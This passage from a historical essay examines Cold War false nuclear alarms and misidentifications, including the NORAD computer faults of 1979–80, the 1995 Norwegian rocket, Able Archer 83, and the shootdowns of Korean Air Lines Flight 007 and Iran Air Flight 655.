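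On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared on the live screens. Bomber crews again started their engines, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reported that the president's airborne command post did not move this time. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

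The best-known story about these alarms may date from June 1980 rather than November 1979. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and a faulty chip that replaced zeros with twos could have produced the figure 2,200, though not 250.

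NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. The government also built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress.

### How operators recognised the errors

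The fault, the apparent attack and the evidence against it differed in the three cases.

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Simulation on live computers | Chip in message equipment | Sunlight in a satellite's sensor |
| Apparent attack | Realistic mass attack | Changing, inconsistent numbers | Five missiles |
| Other sensors | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Radars showed nothing, but could not yet have seen missiles when Petrov decided |
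| Time to judge it false | Under six minutes | Within minutes | About five minutes, by Petrov's account |
| Forces set in motion | Fighters and the president's airborne command post | Bomber crews and a Pacific command aircraft | None known |

Both American faults arose downstream of the sensors, so the usual check between satellites and radars could not stop them. Officers recognised the errors because direct lines from the satellites and radars to the command posts showed that neither had detected anything. The senators' report calls the use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology", which helps because the same natural event is unlikely to cause false detections in both.

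In 1983 the satellite sensor gave a false warning, and the radars could not yet be used to check it. The same glare might have affected a second satellite at the same angle, so the Soviet Union needed one with a different viewing angle. Independent sensors also help only while they are working, and Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that Russia's older satellites could watch for no more than 17 hours a day. Russia has since launched new satellites, but Podvig and Postol disagree about how good they are, according to Washington Monthly.

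Missiles launched from nearby submarines leave less time to assess a warning. On 3 October 1979, a falling piece of rocket appeared on an American west coast radar as a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, recalled hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in the most senior officials but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

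Petrov doubted the warning largely because the attack seemed implausible, as did the officers in June 1980, who saw numbers jump about with no military logic. This reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, because the simulation was meant to look like the attack that planners feared most. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as showing an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. A real attack could also look odd. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had coped so well with stray data could have recognised a genuine attack that followed it.

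Knowing the system's faults helped as well. Petrov knew that Oko was unreliable, and NORAD's staff regularly dealt with ambiguous signals. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In March 1980 a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia sent test data out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone concerned recognised the error at once because they had received 72 hours' notice of the test. But familiarity can make officers slow to believe a real warning, or make their superiors too comfortable with false ones. Shulman wrote after the November alarm that such events were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

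Opinions differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and GAO testimony in 1985 described American forces as "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements partly concern different things, since starting a bomber's engines is a much smaller step than launching a missile. The senators are more convincing on how close the United States came to launching, because good evidence against an attack arrived quickly.

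That evidence might have been less clear in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis at the same time could have made officers more nervous. Soviet forces might also have noticed the American precautions, and in 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might respond by raising their own alert and set off a chain reaction. An official could not rule this out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

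## Harmless activity read as a threat: the Norwegian rocket and Able Archer 83

Russian radar operators tracked a real rocket on 25 January 1995, and Soviet intelligence watched a real NATO exercise in November 1983. The difficulty in both cases was working out what the activity was for, whereas in the alarms of 1979, 1980 and September 1983 nobody had launched anything.

### A research rocket that looked like a missile

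The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research vehicle that Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya in northern Norway. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, they wanted to study a fountain of charged gas that rises from the upper atmosphere thousands of miles into space. The instruments flew north over the Svalbard archipelago and reached a height of nearly 1,500 km.

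Norwegian scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), but this one was much bigger. It was about the size of a Trident II, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning system, later said that civilian rockets and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. He said that on a different trajectory this one could have travelled 3,500 km, far enough to reach Moscow.

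Petrov had doubted his alarm in 1983 partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. An attack with a single missile in 1995 should have looked even less plausible, but the Russian military believed that one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind Russia's radars just before the main attack. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields were working correctly, but even if they detected no launches, the main attack could still be coming. The best evidence against an attack was the good relations between the two countries. In 1994, Yeltsin and President Clinton had agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries.

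The operators at the Olenegorsk radar station reported a possible missile to their superiors. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system, said they had no time to ask for advice and did not want to be blamed for another failure like the one in 1987, when the German teenager Mathias Rust flew past Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. The rocket's course then showed that it was not a threat. An officer told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, in Svalbard, and that no extraordinary action was needed.

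In most accounts, the all-clear came within minutes, but a Russian newspaper reported in 2020 that people who were there remembered the crisis lasting about half an hour. These times may refer to different events, since an officer could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia well before it came down.

### Yeltsin's briefcase

A day after the launch, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told the press that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time because of the rocket. The briefcase, called the Cheget, connects the president to his commanders and lets him authorise a nuclear launch. Yeltsin said he had contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and had followed the rocket from beginning to end.

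The alarming version of the story rests largely on that statement. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the main accounts, including that of Peter Pry, a former CIA official, who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pry argued that no leader had ever opened such a briefcase in response to a threat that seemed real. David Hoffman wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the alert reached all three Russian briefcases and raised readiness throughout the strategic forces. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote in 2013 that he believed Yeltsin's officers had probably told Yeltsin he had to launch.

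Russian specialists mostly disagree. Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Defence Ministry research institute, told Hoffman he saw no danger at all. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepted that the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase but wrote that it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that it reached Yeltsin and thinks it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army. People who knew the system told him the incident was not serious. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day.

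Some Russian officials had reasons to stage the alert. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's military reputation, and on 27 January the newspaper *Kommersant* was already suggesting that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. The services that ran the warning system were also trying to stop the Strategic Missile Forces from taking it over, and a dramatic alert made them look useful. But these motives are not evidence that anyone staged the alert, and the Russian officers who called the incident harmless also had a motive, since they were defending their own system.

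The sceptics are more convincing about the danger, whatever happened to the briefcase. Podvig says that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to one missile, and that standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. The second point is open to dispute, because a CIA study published by the National Security Archive in 2025 describes a Soviet doctrine of launch on warning. Even so, a president talking to his generals while a single rocket flies away from Russia is several steps short of a launch. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces quoted by Chatham House, stressed that even after the president authorises a launch, military crews still have to carry it out. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, was probably about right when he told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had shown "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness".

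### What NATO rehearsed in November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly command-post exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, mostly by exchanging messages about imaginary battles. In 1983 its main phase ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a long series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In the scenario, described by the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons, then nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and finally an all-out attack.

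Soviet intelligence monitored the exercise every year, but the 1983 version was unusual. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the manoeuvres leading up to it brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights that kept radio silence. During Able Archer, some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. NATO had also changed its message formats. In previous years the imaginary forces had started at the highest state of alert, but in 1983 the staff simulated the full rise from normal readiness, which would have sounded more like the approach of a real war to anyone listening in.

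Able Archer 83 also came at a bad time, when the United States was about to put new nuclear missiles in West Germany. In Warsaw Pact exercises, a NATO surprise attack always began from a large training manoeuvre, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### What the Soviet air forces did

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, later calculated that at least 108 aircraft would have been armed and ready if every regiment complied. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming pod because its aircraft had an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded from this request that the squadron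 was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

Documents from the State Department's official history, reposted by the National Security Archive, list further measures. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force cancelled all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It flew over 36 of those missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. According to a later American intelligence report, the alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

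Perroots knew only part of this at the time. When his commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should raise their alert, Perroots said the evidence did not justify it. The report on the 4th Air Army reached him in December. In a 1989 memo, he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything. The State Department deleted the memo from its online history in 2025 without explanation, but the National Security Archive holds a copy.

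### Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was propaganda. Perroots's memo prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to re-examine the question. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board concluded in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the exercise had worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

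The board was more careful than that phrase suggests. It said the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. Its best argument against the propaganda theory was that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the measures in secret. Some CIA analysts replied that Moscow had meant Washington to notice, but secret air force preparations seem poorly suited to that purpose.

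Miles denies that Soviet leaders ever feared Able Archer was cover for an attack. He relies on East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with Soviet officials, whereas the board had only Western sources. An East German military overview described the exercise's script in advance and noted that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in little more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear communications believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

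The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer 83. It had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Miles argues that it would surely have held one over a possible nuclear attack. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was ill and could have consulted advisers at his bedside, but his security detail recalled no emergency visits.

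Much of the original war-scare story came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He described a telegram of 8 or 9 November warning that NATO might be preparing a first strike, and he linked it to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect signs of a surprise attack. Miles found no copy of the telegram. He also shows that RYaN was still a research project, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. But Gordievsky did not know about the air force alert, so the evidence for the alert doesn't depend on him.

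Miles has a harder time explaining the alert. He treats it as a routine response to large NATO manoeuvres and says it ended on 9 November, just as the scenario turned nuclear. If so, Soviet commanders relaxed when a disguised attack would have been most likely, which would be strong evidence that they didn't expect one. But the board reported that the alert ended by 11 November, when flight training resumed, and if it lasted until then, the argument fails. Miles also wrote before 2021, when the State Department published the report on the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations.

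The two sides of the debate are partly answering different questions. No available document shows Soviet leaders considering a pre-emptive strike, and Miles gives good reasons to think they didn't. There is also good evidence that air force commanders took serious precautions, but a commander may arm aircraft against an attack he thinks is quite unlikely. The greater risk was probably in how NATO and the Soviet Union would interpret each other's precautions. According to Perroots, KGB analysts had predicted that NATO would attack from an alert level called State Orange, which its forces were simulating when Minter asked for advice. If Minter had ordered a real alert in response to the Soviet one, those analysts would have seen much of what they had been told to look for.

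### What advance notice can do

Telling Moscow about Able Archer would have helped only a little. The advisory board called it an announced exercise, while Chatham House says that NATO did not tell the Soviets about it but that they knew it was coming. To the extent that the Soviets were worried, they feared that the exercise might disguise an attack, and a state planning such an attack would announce its exercise too. Explaining the new procedures might have been more useful than giving a date. In 1984, British officials drafted a proposal for NATO to inform Moscow routinely of exercises involving nuclear weapons. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, when aircraft stayed on the ground anyway, so American analysts could easily miss a military stand-down.

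Advance notice is more useful for a rocket launch, because observers can check what they see against it. On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, giving the launch site, the areas where the rocket's parts should fall and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. It could not give an exact time because the launch depended on the weather. An operator at Olenegorsk with that letter could have compared the rocket's starting point and course with those Norway had announced. A submarine attack would have been very unlikely to match them, although a match would not have proved that the rocket was harmless.

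The letter never reached the operators. Chatham House reports one account in which the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff, while the American senator Pat Roberts said it got lost in the mail. The Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* wrote in 2014 that Norway had given official warning in time, which makes a failure inside Russia more likely. Norway had also sent notices before its earlier launches, but those rockets were smaller and looked less like missiles, so the Russian system for passing on the letters could have been unreliable for years without causing an alarm.

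The operators in 1995 had nothing comparable to the notice that let everyone recognise the stray test data from Australia at once in March 1980. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but it did not cover a scientific rocket, and Norway had no dedicated channel to Moscow like the one between the superpowers. With such a channel, Norway's notice would probably have reached Moscow, but somebody there would still have had to send it on to Olenegorsk and make sure whoever was on duty five weeks later had seen it.

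## Korean Air Lines Flight 007, misread by both sides

Early on 1 September 1983, two months before Able Archer 83, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Soviet officers had mistaken the airliner for an American spy plane. The Soviet government then wrongly called the flight an American provocation, and the American government wrongly accused the Soviets of knowingly killing civilians.

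The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated twice. In 1983 it had no flight recorders and little Soviet cooperation. It found no sign that the crew knew they were off course, but it could only suggest reasons for the error. Thomas Maertens, a State Department official whose review accompanies the 1986 *Letter to Lee H. Hamilton from J. Edward Fox*, notes that ICAO's own technical commission found flaws in every scenario the investigation suggested. For the second investigation, in 1993, ICAO had tapes from the Soviet command centres and both flight recorders, which Soviet divers had recovered in 1983.

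### How the airliner got lost

Three minutes after leaving Anchorage, where it had refuelled, the aircraft turned to a compass heading of about 245 degrees. The autopilot held that heading for more than five hours, until the attack. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, from the 1993 report, attributes the error to the autopilot not being connected to the inertial navigation system, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements and can steer it along a programmed route. Either the crew never made the switch, or they made it when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles from the route, too far away for the system to take over.

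The instruments made the mistake easy to miss. The navigation system measured progress along the planned route even when the aircraft was far to one side of it, so it counted down to each waypoint almost as usual. A careful crew would still have noticed, because the distances on the display no longer matched the flight plan. But ICAO found that another crew had made the same mistake in May 1983, flying 250 nautical miles off track with the autopilot in the wrong mode. That crew blamed boredom and fatigue. In their last half hour, the pilots of Flight 007 were chatting and joking with the crew of another Korean airliner.

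### Why Soviet officers saw a spy plane

An American RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Boeing 707, was circling off the Kamchatka peninsula that night. It and Flight 007 came no closer than 75 nautical miles to each other, but Soviet radar operators confused them and plotted only one track. The airliner also behaved like earlier intruders, so air-defence officers assumed it was an RC-135.

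That assumption affected what they put on their charts. When radar lost the airliner at 16:37 UTC, the plotters drew a turn to the south, which they expected from their experience of earlier intruders. According to ICAO, controllers sent fighters east to meet the airliner. Nine minutes later radar found it still flying steadily south-west, and the fighters never caught up. The failed prediction should have counted a little against the spy-plane theory, but the officers still believed it.

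As the airliner crossed the Sea of Okhotsk towards Sakhalin island, the commanding general there heard that an RC-135 was coming, although the identification was still provisional. His air-defence units were under pressure because superiors had criticised them for laxity after American aircraft flew over Zelenyy, a Soviet-controlled island, in April (Lepingwell, 1991, *New Soviet Revelations About the KAL-007 Shootdown*). At 17:53 the command ordered its forces to destroy the intruder if it crossed the border. Lieutenant Colonel Gennady Osipovich, flying a Su-15 interceptor, soon caught up with it.

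| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:08 | Osipovich sees the target but cannot tell its type in the dark |
| 18:17 | An air-defence officer says it might be a passenger aircraft |
| 18:18 | Osipovich reports that its navigation lights and flashing beacon are on |
| 18:19 | Ground control tells him to flash his lights and force it to land at his base |
| 18:20 | Ground control tells him to fire a warning burst; the airliner starts to climb |
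| 18:22 | The command orders him to destroy it |
| 18:25:30 | He fires two missiles |
| 18:26:02 | At least one missile hits |

The officers tried to identify the target, but their tests were poor. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135, but a Boeing 747 also has four engines. Someone else, confirming the order to destroy the target, said that an aircraft without lights could not be a passenger plane. ICAO describes confusion on the ground about the lights, even though Osipovich reported that they were on. His report removed the argument for ruling out an airliner, though it did not prove that the target was one.

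They also mistook the climb for an attempt to escape. At 18:15, before Osipovich gave any warning, the pilots had asked Tokyo for permission to climb. According to the timeline in the review that Fox sent to Congress, they reported starting the climb 29 seconds before he fired his cannon. Airliners climb as they burn fuel and get lighter, because they then use less fuel at higher altitudes. But the climb slowed the 747, so Osipovich overshot it, and the officers became even more convinced that it was an RC-135.

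Nobody radioed the airliner, even on the international distress frequency. Osipovich later said he would have lost contact with his controller if he had retuned his radio. He also said his warning burst contained only armour-piercing shells, which would have been invisible at night, though the Russian defence ministry told ICAO that every fourth or fifth round was normally a tracer. The cockpit recording gives no sign that the crew noticed either the shells or the fighter. By then the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace. ICAO concluded that lack of time had become the main concern in the command centres, so officers ordered the attack while some doubt about the aircraft's identity remained.

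### What Osipovich saw

Osipovich gave two incompatible accounts. In 1991 he told the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* that he had no idea the target was a passenger aircraft, and that Soviet pilots did not study foreign civilian types. In 1996 he told a *New York Times* reporter that he had flown alongside it at a distance of 150 to 200 metres and had seen two rows of windows. "I knew this was a civilian plane," he said in the interview, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Pilot Defends Shooting Korean Jet*.

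The earlier account fits the evidence better. Soviet transcripts suggest that he came no closer than 4.5 to 5 km and spent most of the interception 8 to 12 km away, too far to count rows of windows in the dark. But the transcripts can't show what he thought, because by his own account nobody asked him what the plane was and he never told ground controllers it was a Boeing.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, John Hughes, a former State Department official, took the 1996 interview as support for the original American charge. But in that interview Osipovich also said that a civilian type could easily be converted for military use, and he still insisted that no civilian passengers had been on board. If his later account is true, he recognised the type of aircraft but was wrong about who was in it, and the officers who gave him the order would not have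 known even the type.

### Moscow's story of a provocation

The Soviet government first concealed the attack. On 1 September it told Washington and Tokyo that an unidentified aircraft had ignored Soviet fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted that an interceptor had stopped the flight on orders from the ground. Three days later, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, said there was "irrefutable" proof of a planned intelligence operation, although Soviet divers had probably not yet found the wreckage.

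Some of the Soviet account was false. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a top-secret compilation of diplomatic documents, reproduces public statements that the airliner had flown without lights and ignored radio calls. It also quotes instructions to Soviet diplomats at the United Nations to dismiss American recordings as fabricated and not to discuss whether they were authentic. Lepingwell reports that officials told Osipovich what to say in interviews, and that the Soviet navy put a false beacon in deep water to draw American searchers away from the wreck.

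Soviet leaders may still have believed the central charge. The American journalist Seymour Hersh interviewed Ogarkov and Georgi Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister, in May 1984. Hewitt's *Notes on Seymour Hersh's book on 1983 Soviet shootdown* quotes a passage recording Hersh's impression that both men seemed to believe in a deliberate provocation, though they gave him no evidence for it in five days of meetings.

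The Soviet argument illustrates Jervis's point that governments see their rivals as more coordinated than they are. The Soviets reasoned that somebody must have chosen the airliner's route because it passed over military bases, and that American leaders must have prepared their campaign in advance because they condemned the shootdown within days. The Soviets thus treated American outrage as evidence that the plane's accidental intrusion was deliberate.

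The suspicion had some basis, since American aircraft had long probed Soviet air defences. But the spy-flight theory was weak even before the recorders became available. Maertens pointed out that anyone using an airliner to spy would want the Soviets to recognise it as one and force it down, so its crew would have obeyed every signal. Secret American documents don't support the theory either. In a top-secret memo written for officials on 20 September, the CIA (1983) reported only one other American reconnaissance aircraft in the area during the flight, about 2,000 nautical miles from the shootdown.

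### What Washington knew and what it said

On 4 September, President Ronald Reagan told congressional leaders that he had "definite proof" that the Soviets had intentionally shot down an unarmed civilian airplane. The next day he declared that no pilot could have mistaken it for anything else. But J. Edward Fox, an assistant secretary of state, later wrote to a congressman that American intelligence had already concluded by the second day that the Soviets thought they were chasing a reconnaissance aircraft for most, if not all, of the overflight. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* quotes his letters, which became public years after the shootdown. The first intelligence assessment, on 1 September, had noted that the Soviets never referred to the target as an airliner, but also that the pilot should have been able to recognise one.

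At the United Nations, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played Japanese recordings of the Soviet pilots' radio calls. The recordings proved that a Soviet pilot had fired, and *The KAL 007 Shootdown*, a National Security Agency article published by The Intercept in 2017, rightly describes them as a refutation of Soviet denials. They were much weaker evidence of what the Soviets knew about the plane. According to ACIG, a military aviation website, the American transcript contained none of the ground controllers' side of the conversation, so the audience could not follow how the officers giving the orders had identified the target. Alvin Snyder, who made the American videotape shown at the Security Council, later said that the government had deliberately distorted the information behind it, according to Green Left's *US hid evidence on shooting down of Korean airliner*.

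Hersh made the fullest case against the administration in his 1986 book *The Target Is Destroyed*, which he based largely on interviews with American intelligence officials. *U.S. Data Said to Conclude Soviet Mistook Korean Plane* (Engelberg, 1986) summarises an extract. Hersh reported that American listening posts had picked up far more than the pilots' voices, including a message reminding a Sakhalin air base that pilots had to identify an intruder by sight before firing. He concluded that the airliner was not spying and that a series of Soviet blunders had led to the attack.

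The tapes and flight recorders later confirmed both conclusions. They did not support the navigation theory Hersh favoured, in which the crew's first error was to mistype one digit of their coordinates. His charge that American officials knowingly misled the public is harder to judge. The Fox letters show that the contrary intelligence existed before Reagan's speech, but it is not known whether Reagan read it.

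Many American officials sincerely suspected that the Soviets had knowingly shot down an airliner. In *KAL007 Chapter 11.7 Soviet Desk 1981-85 and 11.13 ISCA 1992-95*, a member of the State Department's task force recalls that everyone on it shared this suspicion. There was a precedent from 1978, when a Soviet pilot recognised another Korean airliner as civilian and his superiors ordered him to shoot anyway. Reagan cited that case in his televised address (text at the Reagan Library).

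But a more ordinary explanation was already available. Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, suggested in a *Washington Post* interview published on 4 September, *The Downed Plane*, that after 1978 the Soviets were determined not to let another intruder escape. An American diplomat in Seoul recalled in ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014) that the embassy already understood the Soviet error when Reagan spoke. The diplomat thought Reagan had taken a hard line for political reasons. The American anger was probably real, but the intelligence did not justify Reagan's certainty, and he stood to gain from sounding certain.

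### A deliberate shot at a misidentified target

Osipovich fired deliberately and under orders. The killing of civilians was not deliberate, since there is no good evidence that the people who ordered the shot meant to kill airline passengers. An act can be intentional under one description but not another, depending on what the person believes.

Reagan's claim that the Soviets "intentionally shot down that unarmed civilian airplane" is therefore true in the sense that they intended to shoot down the aircraft in front of them, which was a civilian one. But as far as anyone has shown, they did not intend to shoot down a civilian aircraft. The Soviets misread the airliner's climb in the same way. Its pilots climbed on purpose, but not to escape.

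The Soviet officers bore some blame even though they did not know that the target was an airliner. They had not ruled it out, and one of them had raised the possibility. Holding fire also risked fairly little. An escaping RC-135 would have taken away some intelligence and embarrassed the air-defence forces, while shooting down an airliner could kill hundreds of people. If the officers had judged shooting down an airliner 20 times as bad as letting a spy plane escape, they should have fired only if they were more than 95% sure that it was a spy plane. A provisional identification and some contrails could hardly have made them that sure. They may have been more concerned about the consequences for themselves, since their superiors had already criticised them for letting intruders through.

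"Reckless" would have been a more accurate charge than "deliberate", and still a very serious one. Fox, defending Reagan's early statements, argued that the Soviets had an obligation to identify the aircraft before they fired. Hughes thought that shooting down an unarmed intelligence plane after tracking it for two and a half hours, without contacting the Americans, would have been hardly less reprehensible. Both governments made stronger claims. The Soviet government insisted that its pilots could not have known the plane was an airliner, while Reagan insisted that they must have known. Osipovich could have looked more closely and described what he saw, but because he didn't, he could easily have been mistaken.

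### Relations that autumn

Neither side responded with force. The American sanctions mostly hit Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, which had to close its American offices by 15 September. Thirteen other governments suspended air links with the Soviet Union for two weeks to two months. On 12 September, nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council voted for a resolution calling for an investigation, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

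The two governments also lost a chance to talk because of the dispute. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cancelled his trip to the UN General Assembly, although the Americans had offered to receive him if he came in a Soviet military aircraft. Reagan told the Assembly on 26 September that the tragedy showed how different the Soviet concept of truth was. Petrov had dismissed his false alarm earlier the same day. A few days later *Pravda* printed a statement in which Andropov called the flight a "sophisticated provocation" by American special services and an example of Washington's extreme adventurism.

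Discussion of the airliner became more businesslike after the Assembly session ended. When Gromyko met Secretary of State George Shultz in Stockholm in January 1984, Shultz raised the incident only to discuss radio beacons and better communication between air traffic controllers, according to *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*. Later that year ICAO's member states unanimously recognised a duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, as ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) recalls. That duty does little to protect an airliner mistaken for a military aircraft, so ICAO also issued a manual on how to intercept civil aircraft, which it revised after an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

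## Iran Air Flight 655 and Iran's belief that it was deliberate

On 3 July 1988, five years after the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made a similar mistake. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States called it a tragic accident, but Iran told the International Court of Justice that the crew had not misidentified the aircraft.

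Much of what outsiders know about events on the ship comes from a Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The US Department of Defense published it with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Navy was investigating itself, and the public version has many deletions. But Fogarty had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked the airliner second by second, and these recordings contradict much of what the crew remembered.

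### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking shipping in the Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers. In May 1987 Iraq attacked an American frigate, the *Stark*, by mistake. Revised rules of engagement then stressed that American captains did not have to wait to be shot at. In April 1988 American forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a patrol boat in one day. By July, intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield.

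By the American account, Iranian gunboats fired at the *Vincennes*'s helicopter on the morning of 3 July. The cruiser and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, closed in and opened fire on the boats at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule. It climbed along a commercial air route 20 nautical miles wide that passed almost directly over the *Vincennes*.

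An operator on the cruiser checked the aircraft's transponder and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the device set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large displays. Another officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

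Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on target, which threw books and equipment to the floor of the command centre. He had planned to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Then crew members reported that it was descending. Less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat, Rogers decided to fire. The ship launched two missiles when the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away.

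| | What the *Vincennes* reported that day | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Military code linked to F-14s | Civilian code only |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, after a continuous climb |
| Speed | 445 knots | 383 knots |

At least one crew member who remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet was probably recalling the aircraft's height after the attack, since it fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

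The airliner did not answer any of the American radio warnings. More than half went out on a military frequency that airliners are not equipped to receive. The others used the international distress frequency, but Fogarty found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. He also thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to listen.

A third American ship, the frigate *Sides*, was about 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes*. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a flight for Muslim pilgrims, and the frigate's captain decided the aircraft was not a threat. His decision was easier than Rogers's because it was not heading for his ship.

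### The false descent and the Aegis display

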